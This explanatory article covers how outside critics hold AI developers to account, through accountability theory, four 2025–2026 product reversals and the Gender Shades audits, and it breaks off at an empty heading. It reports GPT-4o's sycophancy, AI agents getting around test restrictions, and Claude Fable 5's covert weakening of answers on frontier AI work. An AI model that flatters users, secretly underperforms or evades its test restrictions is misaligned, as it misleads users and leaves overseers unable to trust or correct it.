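# Public scrutiny and stakeholder accountability of AI developers

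## What does it mean to hold an AI developer to account?

Public scrutiny of AI developers is testing, questioning and criticism by people who have no legal power over them. A developer here is a company that builds an AI model and decides how to release it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its scrutineers include academics, independent evaluators, journalists, campaign groups, ordinary users and the company's own staff. They use informal pressure, which relies on reputation, custom, staff or argument to change a company's conduct. The alternative is formal regulation, which sets legal duties that a public authority or court can enforce. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) judged that neither the market nor the law was yet strong enough to make AI products reliably accountable.

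In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch professor of public administration Mark Bovens complained that the concept "resembles a dustbin filled with good intentions". He offered a much narrower definition, which Kun and other writers on AI have since adopted. Bovens was trying to establish whether European Union officials answered to anyone, but his definition can also apply to private companies, whose powers no parliament delegated to them, because it doesn't depend on delegation. Courts and professional associations, for example, hold people to account without having hired them.

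### Bovens's definition, step by step

Accountability, for Bovens, is a relationship between two parties. It has these parts:

1. **An actor**, whose conduct is in question. The actor can be a person or an organisation. With AI it makes most sense to treat the company as the actor, because a chatbot can generate an apology but nobody can fine it.
2. **A forum**, the person or body that receives the account. Bovens's examples include a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court and an audit office. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), which applies his definition to machine learning, adds that people whom an actor has harmed through blameworthy conduct almost always belong to the forum.
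3. **An obligation to explain and justify.** The obligation may come from law, from custom (the press conference after a disaster) or from the actor's own promise (a voluntary audit). Either way the actor must feel bound to give an account to this particular forum. Publicity material for the world at large doesn't count.
4. **Questions.** The forum can interrogate the actor and challenge what it hears.
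5. **Judgement.** The forum can approve the conduct or condemn it.
6. **Possible consequences.** These range from fines and dismissal to bad publicity, and they can include rewards.

Some scholars hold that reporting and debate are enough for accountability. Bovens thought that a sanction must also be possible, because otherwise an actor is merely volunteering information. In his view, a forum that hears the account and could impose a sanction, but decides to do nothing, has still held the actor to account. He preferred the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints) often wins redress without any power to punish.

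The forum also does not have to bring about the consequences itself. An audit office exposes waste, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses the agency. Bovens called this diagonal accountability, as distinct from vertical accountability, where the forum has formal power over the actor, and horizontal accountability, where an organisation explains itself to the public more or less voluntarily. Most outside scrutiny of AI companies is horizontal at best. It becomes diagonal when someone with power, such as a regulator or a large customer, is following it.

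Two later additions are useful. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, lists standards as a separate element, since a forum needs something to judge conduct against. Kun argues that punishing past conduct is only a tool for getting better conduct later, and so adds a final stage in which the developer updates the system.

### Transparency, answerability, accountability

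People often use "transparent", "answerable" and "accountable" interchangeably, but they mean different things. A developer is transparent when information about its conduct is available, for example when it publishes poor test results for a new model. It is answerable when it must reply to questions about that conduct, as when a parliamentary committee can summon its chief executive to explain why the company released the model anyway. It is accountable only if it could face consequences for a bad explanation.

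Bovens regarded transparency as a precondition for accountability because a forum can't judge what it can't see, but information can be published without any particular forum examining it. Answering for a decision is also different from being accountable for it. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies record who made each consequential decision and who objected beforehand, but they acknowledge that naming people is merely decorative if the record can't change anything.

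A company consults the public when it asks for comments on a draft policy before acting, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense concerns what the company has already done. The two can influence each other, since a company that expects hard questions may act more carefully.

One difficulty with the definition is its low bar for consequences. If bad publicity counts, a hostile newspaper article alone might seem to make a company accountable. Bovens thought it necessary to check case by case whether interest groups, charities and customers are full accountability forums, because they often lack the means to pass judgement or impose a sanction.

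### Developers, analysts and advocates

Developers know the most about their models because they hold the training data, the internal test results and the records of how people use their products, and only they can change the models. But their knowledge is incomplete. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised network traffic in May 2026 but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had been getting around the restrictions on their tests. Developers also want to sell products and keep their competitive position, and a company that slows down alone to check its work can't make its rivals do the same.

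Analysts are outside academics, evaluators and specialist writers who test AI systems or examine company documents. They know how a model behaves when they probe it, and they can compare one company with another, but they generally can't see how a company built and safeguarded its system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes those details as largely opaque to users, insurers, investors and policymakers, and proposes audits that would give independent examiners secure access to non-public information. Analysts mostly want accurate findings and the access that makes them possible. They can publish, and some grade companies side by side in scorecards. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* presents scorecards as a way to both measure and influence companies. At most laboratories, outsiders who disagree with a decision can ask, warn or publish but can't stop it, according to Rosenbacke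 and colleagues.

Advocates press for change on behalf of a cause or of the people a system affects. They tend to know what happened to a particular person, such as a patient, a job applicant or a teenager. That knowledge matters because testing before release misses many problems. *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* (Percy and d'Avila Garcez, 2026) points out that users, civil society groups and firms building on a model are often the ones who spot failures. To get a remedy or a rule, advocates can campaign, organise customers and lobby legislators. They usually need analysts to show that one bad case is part of a pattern, and analysts may need advocates to get anyone to act on a finding.

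These groups overlap. A journalist may run tests, and an employee who discloses a problem has a developer's knowledge and temporarily shares an advocate's aims.

### Leaving and complaining

Users also have some power. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1980), a set of later reflections on the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book of the same name, discusses two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave it, which Hirschman called exit, or complain to it, which he called voice. Leaving is usually easy for the customer, but a customer who leaves silently gives the firm very little information. Complaining takes time and effort, and people are always tempted to let someone else do it, but the firm learns what went wrong.

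Exit and voice both depend on the customer noticing poor quality. Anyone can tell whether an orange is sweet, but sellers of medical services, drugs or cars know far more than buyers do. Hirschman doubted that either exit or voice would protect buyers well enough in those markets, and some public intervention or self-policing by sellers seemed necessary to him.

Language models look like an extreme case of this. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug doesn't know the answer, and a wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one. If she becomes suspicious and switches to another chatbot, it may have the same fault. Hirschman described markets in which unhappy customers move between equally poor suppliers, so each firm gains customers as fast as it loses them and may never learn that anyone is dissatisfied.

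Users who complain face the same obstacle. A user sees only her own conversations, so she can't tell a fluke from a pattern, or whether the trouble comes from the training data, the instructions another firm added, or last week's update. Percy and d'Avila Garcez note that developers revise their most advanced models without announcing a schedule, so the model she complains about may already have changed.

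Percy and d'Avila Garcez also observe that the owners of these models only weakly understand the models' new capabilities and limitations. Hirschman considered similar services, using day care for small children as his example, where demand grew faster than anyone's knowledge of how to provide them well. He thought voice was especially valuable in such cases because producers themselves need educating. He also expected people to use it more when a fault endangers health or safety than when it merely annoys them. Complaints about AI are therefore unusually hard to make well, but probably unusually useful when someone manages it. Much of analysts' work is making these complaints on users' behalf, drawing on hundreds of test conversations instead of one.

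### What companies publish about themselves

Outsiders mostly start from three kinds of company document. A system card is released with a particular model and describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework is a policy, covering many models, on which dangers the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A risk report is a periodic written argument about how much danger the company's models pose.

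In Bovens's terms, a system card supplies information about conduct, and a risk report comes closer to a justification of it. The safety framework is the nearest thing to a standard, since it lets an outsider compare what a company did with what it promised. A well-made framework uses "if-then" rules. If a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, the company must have certain protections in place, and it pauses if it can't.

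Few AI developers' safety frameworks are definite about what the company must do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) checked the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young field, and the study graded only written commitments, so companies may do more or less in practice. The wording of the frameworks is more telling than the scores. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision. An outsider can't show that a company broke a commitment if the company only said it "may consider" a step.

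Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. A framework is a voluntary commitment, a public promise that the company has no legal duty to keep, unless a law makes it binding, as laws in California and the European Union now partly do. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026), an opinion piece by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, criticises Anthropic for rewriting its framework. Earlier versions included a pledge not to train or deploy models until adequate safety measures were in place. According to the piece, the February 2026 revision virtually removed that pledge.

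### An invented case: the chatbot and the blood thinner

Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a health app whether she can take ibuprofen for her back. The app runs on a large developer's chatbot, which wrongly tells her that a normal dose is fine. The two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding, and she ends up in hospital. Her son posts the conversation online. A university pharmacist then asks the chatbot 200 similar questions and gets dangerous advice in 30 of the answers. A patients' group takes up the finding, and a newspaper reports it.

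With informal pressure alone, there is an actor, but the developer blames the app firm's instructions and the app firm blames the model. Bovens called this the problem of many hands. The family, the pharmacist, the patients' group and the newspaper's readers make up a forum of sorts, though no one speaks for all of them.

The first gap is in the obligation to explain. The developer's press office feels it has to respond, but it only puts out two sentences saying that the company takes safety seriously and that users should consult a doctor. The pharmacist wants to know whether the company tested for drug interactions before release, what it found, and how many other people received the same advice. The company can leave these questions unanswered, and nobody outside it has the records. There is also no agreed standard for judging the company. The newspaper calls it reckless, the pharmacist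 reports a 15% failure rate, and the company replies that doctors make mistakes too.

The company may still face consequences. It may lose customers, or it may be embarrassed enough to fix the fault within a week, and the pharmacist can rerun the 200 questions to check. The embarrassment would count as a consequence under Bovens's definition, but it depends on the story staying in the news, and the company may judge that it won't. The informal version of accountability includes no binding duty to explain, no right to press the questions, and no judgement that anyone has to accept.

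In another version of this case, a regulator has legal authority over medical advice from chatbots. The law names the developer as the responsible party, so it is clear who the actor is, and the regulator is a single, identifiable forum. The regulator orders the company to hand over its test records by a fixed date. Its investigators ask who saw the results on drug interactions and why the release went ahead. They compare the answers with a written standard for medical accuracy, and they can fine the company or order it to switch the feature off until it passes a new test. Even if they find that the company behaved reasonably and close the case, the company has still been accountable, because they could have decided otherwise.

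If a human doctor had given the same advice, a disciplinary tribunal would have assessed how far the doctor's performance met professional standards. The regulator can't do quite the same with a model, since the company's engineers may not know why it gave that answer. But the regulator can judge the decisions people made about testing the model, releasing it and responding to the first complaints. It also needs someone to bring the case to its attention, which happens here because the son posted the conversation and the pharmacist showed that the answer was not a one-off.

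## How does outside criticism change a released AI product?

Outside criticism gets a fault fixed in several steps, as in the invented warfarin case. Someone learns of the fault, specialists work out what it means, others spread the news, the company responds and changes something, and outsiders check the change.

In practice, the process can break down at any of these steps. A fault that outsiders cannot see draws no complaints. Specialists may disagree about whether a fault matters. The company may answer an easier question than the one its critics asked, or make a change that outsiders cannot verify. Four episodes from 2025 and 2026 ended quite differently. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each changed a product within days. Google mostly kept its policy despite criticism from a mayor, two senators and some of the largest school districts in the United States.

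### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 as the public version of a model it otherwise offered, as Mythos 5, only to a small number of vetted partners. Fable came with classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests on risky subjects. If a request about cybersecurity or biology triggered a classifier, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice.

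Anthropic handled requests about building advanced AI differently. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, traced the dispute that followed to one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card. Anthropic wrote there that it would limit Fable's effectiveness on "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most capable language models, such as designing their chips or building the systems that train them. Fable would still answer these requests, but less well, and the user wouldn't know. Anthropic said it might do this by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran (with "steering vectors"), or retraining a small part of the model. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

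Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains the limits as a safety measure. The company worried that Claude would help other developers build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards, though it was unsure how severe that risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models. Anthropic explained why it had hidden the limits only after the criticism, in a statement that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison reproduced. People can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly and block very few innocent requests.

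Outsiders learned of the policy from Anthropic's system card. On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, a reader copied out the paragraph in the thread *System Card* 52 minutes after the document appeared there. Outsiders would have had great difficulty discovering the policy any other way. The limits applied to a tiny share of requests, and their only symptom was a worse answer, which chatbots also give for ordinary reasons. To detect the limits by testing, someone would have needed an unrestricted copy of the same model for comparison. The episode therefore depended on Anthropic disclosing the policy, which creates an awkward incentive for companies, because a developer that used the same hidden limits but left them out of its system card might never have had to apologise.

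Specialists then explained what the paragraph meant in practice. Ready, the developer of a small travel app, said that ordinary software firms now train AI models, so their work is hard to separate from "frontier" development. If Claude gave him bad advice on one of these models, he couldn't tell whether Claude was confused, the problem couldn't be solved, or a hidden rule had taken effect. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds openly available models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that gets less intelligent without notifying him is "categorically misaligned". He also asked why Anthropic hadn't simply used a classifier, as it had for the other risky subjects.

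The criticism spread within a day. Willison (2026) reposted the paragraph with highlights on 10 June, and reporters at Fortune and Wired asked Anthropic about it. Some coverage was inaccurate. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that researchers had noticed the model behaving oddly and that its documentation didn't disclose the restriction, but people had learned about the restriction from the documentation.

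Critics objected to the policy for different reasons. Some objected to its secrecy. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, called it "secret sabotage", and Goldman reported that he also thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the limits themselves. He argued that Anthropic would go on using its best model for AI research while hampering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power without stopping the technology's advance. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, said that the restrictions would slow scientific work on diseases such as cancer. Some AI safety experts who normally side with the company also criticized the policy, so Anthropic couldn't easily dismiss the complaints as coming from people who dislike safeguards.

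Anthropic responded on 10 June, telling Fortune that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It apologised and said it would make the safeguards visible. From that week, flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice to the user, as with cybersecurity and biology. Programmers who connect their own software to Claude would receive a reason for each refusal. On 11 June the company issued a revised system card and noted in the changelog that it had replaced the description of the original safeguards.

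Anthropic kept the limits on frontier AI development. It had met the complaint about secrecy almost exactly and adopted more or less the classifier Lambert asked about, but Howard's objection applied as much as before. Willison thought dropping the whole category of refusals would have been much better. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long analyses of AI releases, disagreed in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He considered the hidden version a serious mistake, fixed within 48 hours, but thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons, including competitive ones, for not wanting others to build frontier models with Fable.

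Anthropic warned that, while it refined the classifiers, the fix might cause them to flag more of users' harmless requests. The fix was easy for the company to make because the policy affected very little traffic and the system for handing requests to Opus 4.8 already existed.

Outsiders could check only part of the change. A user who asks for help with a training system can see whether the notice appears, and anyone can read the revised card. Outsiders can't confirm that Anthropic no longer weakens any answers in secret, for the same reason that testing was unlikely to reveal the original policy. In a note added to Interconnects on 11 June, Lambert praised the quick change but said it didn't fully repair the broken trust.

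### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI's trouble in April 2025 came from a mistake rather than a deliberate policy like Anthropic's. An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, so it flattered and agreed with users too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the model validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

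In one stage of training, the model writes answers, receives scores for them, and becomes more likely to write the kinds that score well. OpenAI said the update added a new source of scores, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main score that limited flattery.

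Before the launch, some of OpenAI's own expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But no test in the release process measured sycophancy, the formal evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI decided to rely on those results rather than the testers' judgement.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users, AI experts and former executives complained, according to VentureBeat (2025). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has a whole section against sycophancy. Critics could therefore hold OpenAI to a rule it had already adopted.

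By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was not meeting its expectations. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation), and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. This was again an easy fix because the older model was still available, but restoring it also undid whatever the update had improved.

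Critics also got a better explanation from OpenAI. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (OpenAI, 2025), the company's first post, said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and thanked everyone who had spoken up. Willison (2025) called that account "relatively thin" but welcomed the much longer one that followed on 2 May, which included the admission about the overruled testers. In it, OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good. Nobody could have compelled OpenAI to publish any of this, but it did answer the follow-up question, which is part of what Bovens meant by a forum being able to interrogate an actor.

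Checking those promises is harder than checking the rollback. A regular user could probably tell that the flattery had eased. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator compared what he said were the model's hidden instructions before and after the change. Neither method shows whether OpenAI has since held back a launch because its testers were uneasy. Six months later, Georgetown Law (2025) published a long list of questions about AI companies and sycophancy that the public still couldn't answer. The former officials of American consumer protection agencies who compiled it asked how many complaints each company had logged, how quickly it resolved them, and how many independent audits of its models' behaviour had taken place. By then OpenAI had released some figures on conversations involving mental distress, but it warned that later measurements might not be comparable.

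### Strangers' faces on Instagram

People needed very little specialist knowledge to understand Meta's mistake in July 2026. On 7 July the company launched Muse Image, an image generator with a feature that let people tag a public Instagram account and use its photos in a new picture. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2026) explained that anyone who knew a person's username could generate images of that person's face without permission. Meta did not notify the person, and it had switched the feature on by default for public accounts. CyberInsider reported that many affected users raised the issue themselves, and that Instagram's help pages confirmed the default setting.

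Organisations with large audiences immediately joined the criticism. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) quoted the campaign group Public Citizen, which called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy, and the Hollywood talent agency CAA, which demanded that Meta get people's consent first. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA told its members and all other Instagram users to opt out and showed them how. The actor Hannah Einbinder did the same, according to Bueno Rebolledo and Dey in *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*. The union combined what Hirschman calls voice and exit by complaining publicly while helping people remove their photos from the product. Each account that opted out would have made the feature less valuable.

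On 10 July, Axios asked Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, about the criticism, and he said the company was "being thoughtful" about its next steps. Meta withdrew the feature later that day, about 77 hours after announcing it. It announced the withdrawal in an update to its launch post, *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), and acknowledged that the feature had "missed the mark".

Meta removed one way of prompting the image generator but kept the generator and its plans to offer it to advertisers within weeks. Any user can confirm that tagging a stranger no longer works, but PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on online advertising, noted that Meta didn't disclose how many images people had made or how many accounts they had drawn on. It also asked whether advertisers would have to opt in to Muse Image or would find it already switched on. Weeks earlier, the outdoor retailer REI had discovered that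 Meta had automatically enrolled it in a different AI tool, which had turned one of its bicycle photographs into a visibly deformed picture. When Meta removed the tagging feature, it made no general promise to stop enrolling people by default.

### Google Search in schools

Google's policy hardly changed in November 2026, although headlines described another reversal. *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools* (Schwartz, 2026) reported the company's announcement on 3 November that Search and its Gemini AI services would be "entirely off" for American school pupils until administrators switched them on. The difficulty was that Search now includes AI Overviews, which are short generated summaries above the ordinary results, and a chatbot-like AI Mode. Google's vice president for education, Chris Phillips, told the New York Times that students at schools that banned Google's AI would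 have no access to Search either.

*Google Tries to Walk Back Controversial School AI Policy Following Political Backlash* (Yildirim, 2026) cites a recent assessment by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, which rated the AI in Google Search an "unacceptable risk" for children and teenagers. The group's researchers found that AI Mode completed every homework assignment they gave it, and that the AI features missed clear signs of suicidal thinking. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley cited the assessment in a letter to Google's chief executive. New York Mayor Zohran Mamdani, who had recently banned generative AI for pupils up to eighth grade, accused Google of using monopoly power to force AI into public schools.

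Google said the same day that schools would have "more choice, not less", because they could turn on Search, Gemini and Gemini Notebook separately. It also said that AI Mode and AI Overviews would guide students through problems step by step instead of giving them quick answers. Neither statement addressed the main objection, which was that schools still couldn't have Search without the AI inside it. *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (Carrillo, 2026) reported the same condition ten days later, and *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) reported that it was still in place on 1 December. Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, called the announcement a "very cynical effort" to hold districts hostage.

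Los Angeles then made the change itself. Shanklin (2026), in *LA school district blocks Google's AI search features*, reported that by late November the district was blocking the AI features while keeping Search, apparently with another company's software. TechSpot's *Google says AI can't be separated from Search* (2026) reported that the change appeared over a single weekend, and mentioned a local group, Schools Beyond Screens LA, that had been pushing for limits on screen time. Altavena (2026), in *A big fight over a little box of text*, reported that in December Chicago was resisting too, and software firms were competing to sell districts a workaround. A pupil can easily check this kind of fix by searching for a word such as "mitochondria" and seeing whether a summary appears. But it protects only the pupils whose districts can find and manage the extra software.

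### Would the companies have changed course anyway?

A company that reverses a decision after criticism may have done so for other reasons. Its statement that it listened is weak evidence, because companies like to appear responsive. None of these episodes has a comparison group, such as a similar product with the same fault and no critics. Researchers who have measured the effects of audits have had firmer evidence, but here one can still ask what else might have produced each change.

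The rival explanation is strongest for GPT-4o, because OpenAI might well have withdrawn the update without public complaints. The flattery was an accident, so the company and its critics wanted the same thing, and OpenAI was already monitoring the update when the complaints arrived. It attributes its decision to "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", which doesn't separate angry posts from the company's own data. Still, OpenAI's metrics had looked good until then, and the thumbs-up data had helped to cause the problem. By explaining what was wrong, people probably gave OpenAI information that was missing from its ratings, and so brought the rollback forward. The evidence of outside influence is stronger for OpenAI's second, fuller explanation, which answered a criticism that Willison had made in public.

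Anthropic and Meta, by contrast, had released products that worked as intended, so no monitoring system would have reported a malfunction. Anthropic had examined its hidden limits closely before launch. The system card records that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures, and that the model raised concerns when the company interviewed it about them. Anthropic released the product after it considered the central concerns resolved. About a day of outside criticism then led it to make the limits visible, which its internal process had not done. Anthropic might have made this change eventually, since it had chosen the hidden version partly to save time, but the original paragraph didn't describe the arrangement as temporary.

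Either company might also have wanted to end a row quickly for financial reasons. Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public just over a week before the release, and Meta was about to offer Muse Image to advertisers. Meta may also have feared lawsuits from people whose faces it had used. These motives are compatible with the claim that criticism worked, because informal pressure usually works by making a company worry about its customers, investors or legal position. Without the critics, there would also have been no row. But the timing seems to have helped, and the same complaint might have achieved less in a quieter month.

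The step-by-step guidance is the part that changed at Google, and it is the part least likely to have been a response to the uproar. A company can't design a new way of tutoring students in an afternoon, so Google was presumably preparing it before 3 November. Google may have been responding to earlier criticism, including the restrictions that schools had introduced during the year.

How much a company had to change seems to explain its response better than how prominent its critics were. Anthropic redirected a small share of its traffic, OpenAI restored a model it still had, and Meta deleted one feature. Google would have had to offer a version of its main product without AI, only months after its head of Search had described that product as "AI Search through and through". The technical obstacle can't have been enormous, given what Los Angeles managed from outside, so Google's reluctance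 looks more strategic than technical. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and reversals like the first three attract attention because they are quick. Including longer disputes, such as the one over sexualised images from xAI's chatbot Grok, would make public criticism look less effective.

Whether a company changes its product depends on whether critics can get its attention, as well as on cost. The people who objected to Fable's limits included a former White House adviser and well-known researchers, and an actors' union backed the Instagram complaint. Ready had only a small travel app, but Willison shared Ready's discovery with a larger readership. People without such connections are at a disadvantage, and some don't know that they have anything to complain about. GPT-4o's flattery was most dangerous to users whose delusions it encouraged, and those users may be more inclined to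 press the thumbs-up button than to report a fault.

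## Does naming a product's faults make companies fix them?

Firmer evidence that criticism changes products comes from an older technology, the face analysis software sold in 2017 and 2018. Researchers tested three companies' products and publicly named the companies. A follow-up study tested the updated products on the same photographs, along with products from two rivals that the first study had left out. This kind of testing is called an external audit because the testers are independent of the company, whether or not it cooperates.

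### The Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labelled photographs of faces "male" or "female". It covered the versions on offer in April and May 2017. Each company sold its classifier through an API, which lets a customer's program send in a photo and get an answer back. The researchers could therefore run a black-box test, comparing the classifiers' answers with the correct ones without seeing the code or training data. Any customer could have done the same without asking permission. Because the researchers tested the classifiers directly, rather than an app another firm had built on them, none of the three companies could blame someone else's product, as the developer did in the warfarin case.

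In an existing US government test set of photographs, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women, so a product could get every one of them wrong and still score above 95%. Buolamwini and Gebru built a new test set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries with many women in parliament. A dermatologist made the final rating of each person's skin type on a standard six-point scale. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the new set.

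The products were between 87.9% and 93.7% accurate overall, but they misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men. Random guessing would give an error rate of 50%. The pattern held when the researchers looked only at the South African portraits, which were consistent in quality and showed a wide range of skin types. They checked this because the European portraits tended to be sharper, which might have explained the difference. Every mistake Microsoft's product made on the South African portraits was on a darker-skinned woman.

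The release of the results followed a practice from computer security called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a security hole in a program usually tells the maker privately, allows some time for a repair, and then publishes the finding even if the maker hasn't fixed it. On 19 December 2017, the three companies received the paper with all company names removed. The New York Times reported the findings on 9 February 2018, and the published paper named the companies. A video and a website explained the results to people who don't read conference papers.

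### The retest

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Buolamwini and Raji repeated the test on 21 August 2018. They added Amazon, because police were using its face recognition software, and Kairos, a small firm whose founder had responded publicly to the first study. The gap in the table is the difference between each product's highest and lowest error rates among the groups tested.

| Company | Error on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Gap, 2017 (points) | Gap, 2018 (points) | New version after private notice |
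|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 16.97% | 34.4 | 16.71 | 66 days |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.52% | 20.8 | 1.52 | 189 days |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 | 3.6 | 190 days |
| Amazon (not named in 2018) | no test | 31.37% | no test | 31.37 | – |
| Kairos (not named in 2018) | no test | 22.50% | no test | 22.50 | – |

All three named companies improved most on the group they had served worst, and their overall error rates fell too. IBM's product still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women.

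### Did the audit cause the improvement?

The companies' own announcements suggest that being named prompted the fixes. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they released their new versions, whereas Google and OpenAI acknowledged no particular critic in the episodes above. In August 2018, the two companies that Gender Shades had left out also performed much as the other three had before they were named. The founder of one of them, Kairos, knew about the problem and had written about it, yet its product still failed on more than a fifth of darker-skinned women.

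But nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so we can't rule out that they were improving just as quickly from a worse start. The researchers also did not choose the companies at random. They picked the first three largely for their market position and public demonstrations, and the other two for reasons connected with the controversy. The concentration of the gains among darker-skinned women is also weaker evidence than it looks, because error rates for lighter-skinned men were already close to zero and any general improvement would have shown up mostly in the other groups.

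The dates suggest that the private warning mattered as well as the publicity. Sixty-six days from 19 December is 23 February, two weeks after the New York Times article. Improving a classifier takes time, so IBM had probably started work before the public heard anything, knowing that publication was coming. Gebru, a co-author of the paper, worked at Microsoft Research when it came out, whereas most auditors can't count on a sympathetic colleague inside the company they audit.

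A later test provides some of the missing evidence. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) examined several products in October 2019, nine months after the follow-up had named Amazon. On gender, the gap between groups was now 0.50 points for Amazon and 0.25 for Microsoft. It was 19.10 points for Clarifai, which neither earlier audit had covered. The photographs differed from those in the follow-up, so Amazon's fall from 31.37 points isn't an exact measurement. Still, a company had again improved after an audit named it, while one that hadn't been audited lagged.

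The same test also showed the method's main weakness. Microsoft and Amazon had apparently fixed the task that critics measured but not a related one. When their products guessed people's ages instead, the gap between groups was about 29 points. Fixing a fault could also create new problems. In response to the audit, IBM built a more varied collection of faces using Flickr photographs whose owners had never agreed to help train face recognition.

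### Amazon's objections

IBM described its dealings with Buolamwini as fruitful, but Amazon attacked the research. Matt Wood, who ran AI at the company's cloud computing division, made its case in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. His main complaint was that the researchers had tested facial analysis, which includes guessing someone's gender, while police use facial recognition. Facial recognition matches a face to a particular person and, he said, relies on different technology and training data. He also said that the researchers had used an outdated version of the software and ignored its confidence scores. Amazon's own test of more than 12,000 images, covering six ethnic groups, had found no significant difference in accuracy.

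*Note to Press* (2019), from the American technology policy think tank ITIF, stressed the importance of confidence thresholds. When IBM ran its own version of the test and counted only answers its software gave with more than 99% confidence, it got an error rate of 3.46%, compared with the researchers' 16.97%.

A customer who discards doubtful answers will see fewer mistakes, so that objection is partly right. But Buolamwini and Gebru had already plotted IBM's confidence scores, which were close to the maximum for lighter-skinned people and ranged down to about 75% for darker-skinned women. A strict cut-off would therefore discard more of the answers for darker-skinned women, and the product would fail them by giving no answer instead of a wrong one.

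Buolamwini answered Amazon in a long post, which Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed* summarised. She argued that any system that analyses faces needs checking for bias, and that police can use a gender guess to narrow a search. She also argued that software can be confident and wrong, that customers often leave the default settings alone, and that Amazon hadn't disclosed enough about the faces in its own test for anyone to assess it. A sheriff's office in Oregon that used the software somewhat undercut Amazon's position on confidence when it told reporters, "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold."

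Amazon's objection about the version tested was stronger. It had updated the product in November 2018, two months before the results came out, so the published figures no longer described what it was selling. The comparison between companies still holds, because the researchers tested all five companies' products on the same day in August 2018. The update also raises the question of why Amazon made it. Insurance Journal's *MIT Researcher Exposing Bias in Facial Recognition Tech Triggers Amazon's Wrath* (2019) reported that Buolamwini had emailed Jeff Bezos, Amazon's chief executive, in the summer of 2018.

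Wood was right that gender classification and face matching are different tasks, but bias was a concern in both. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

### What happened to police use

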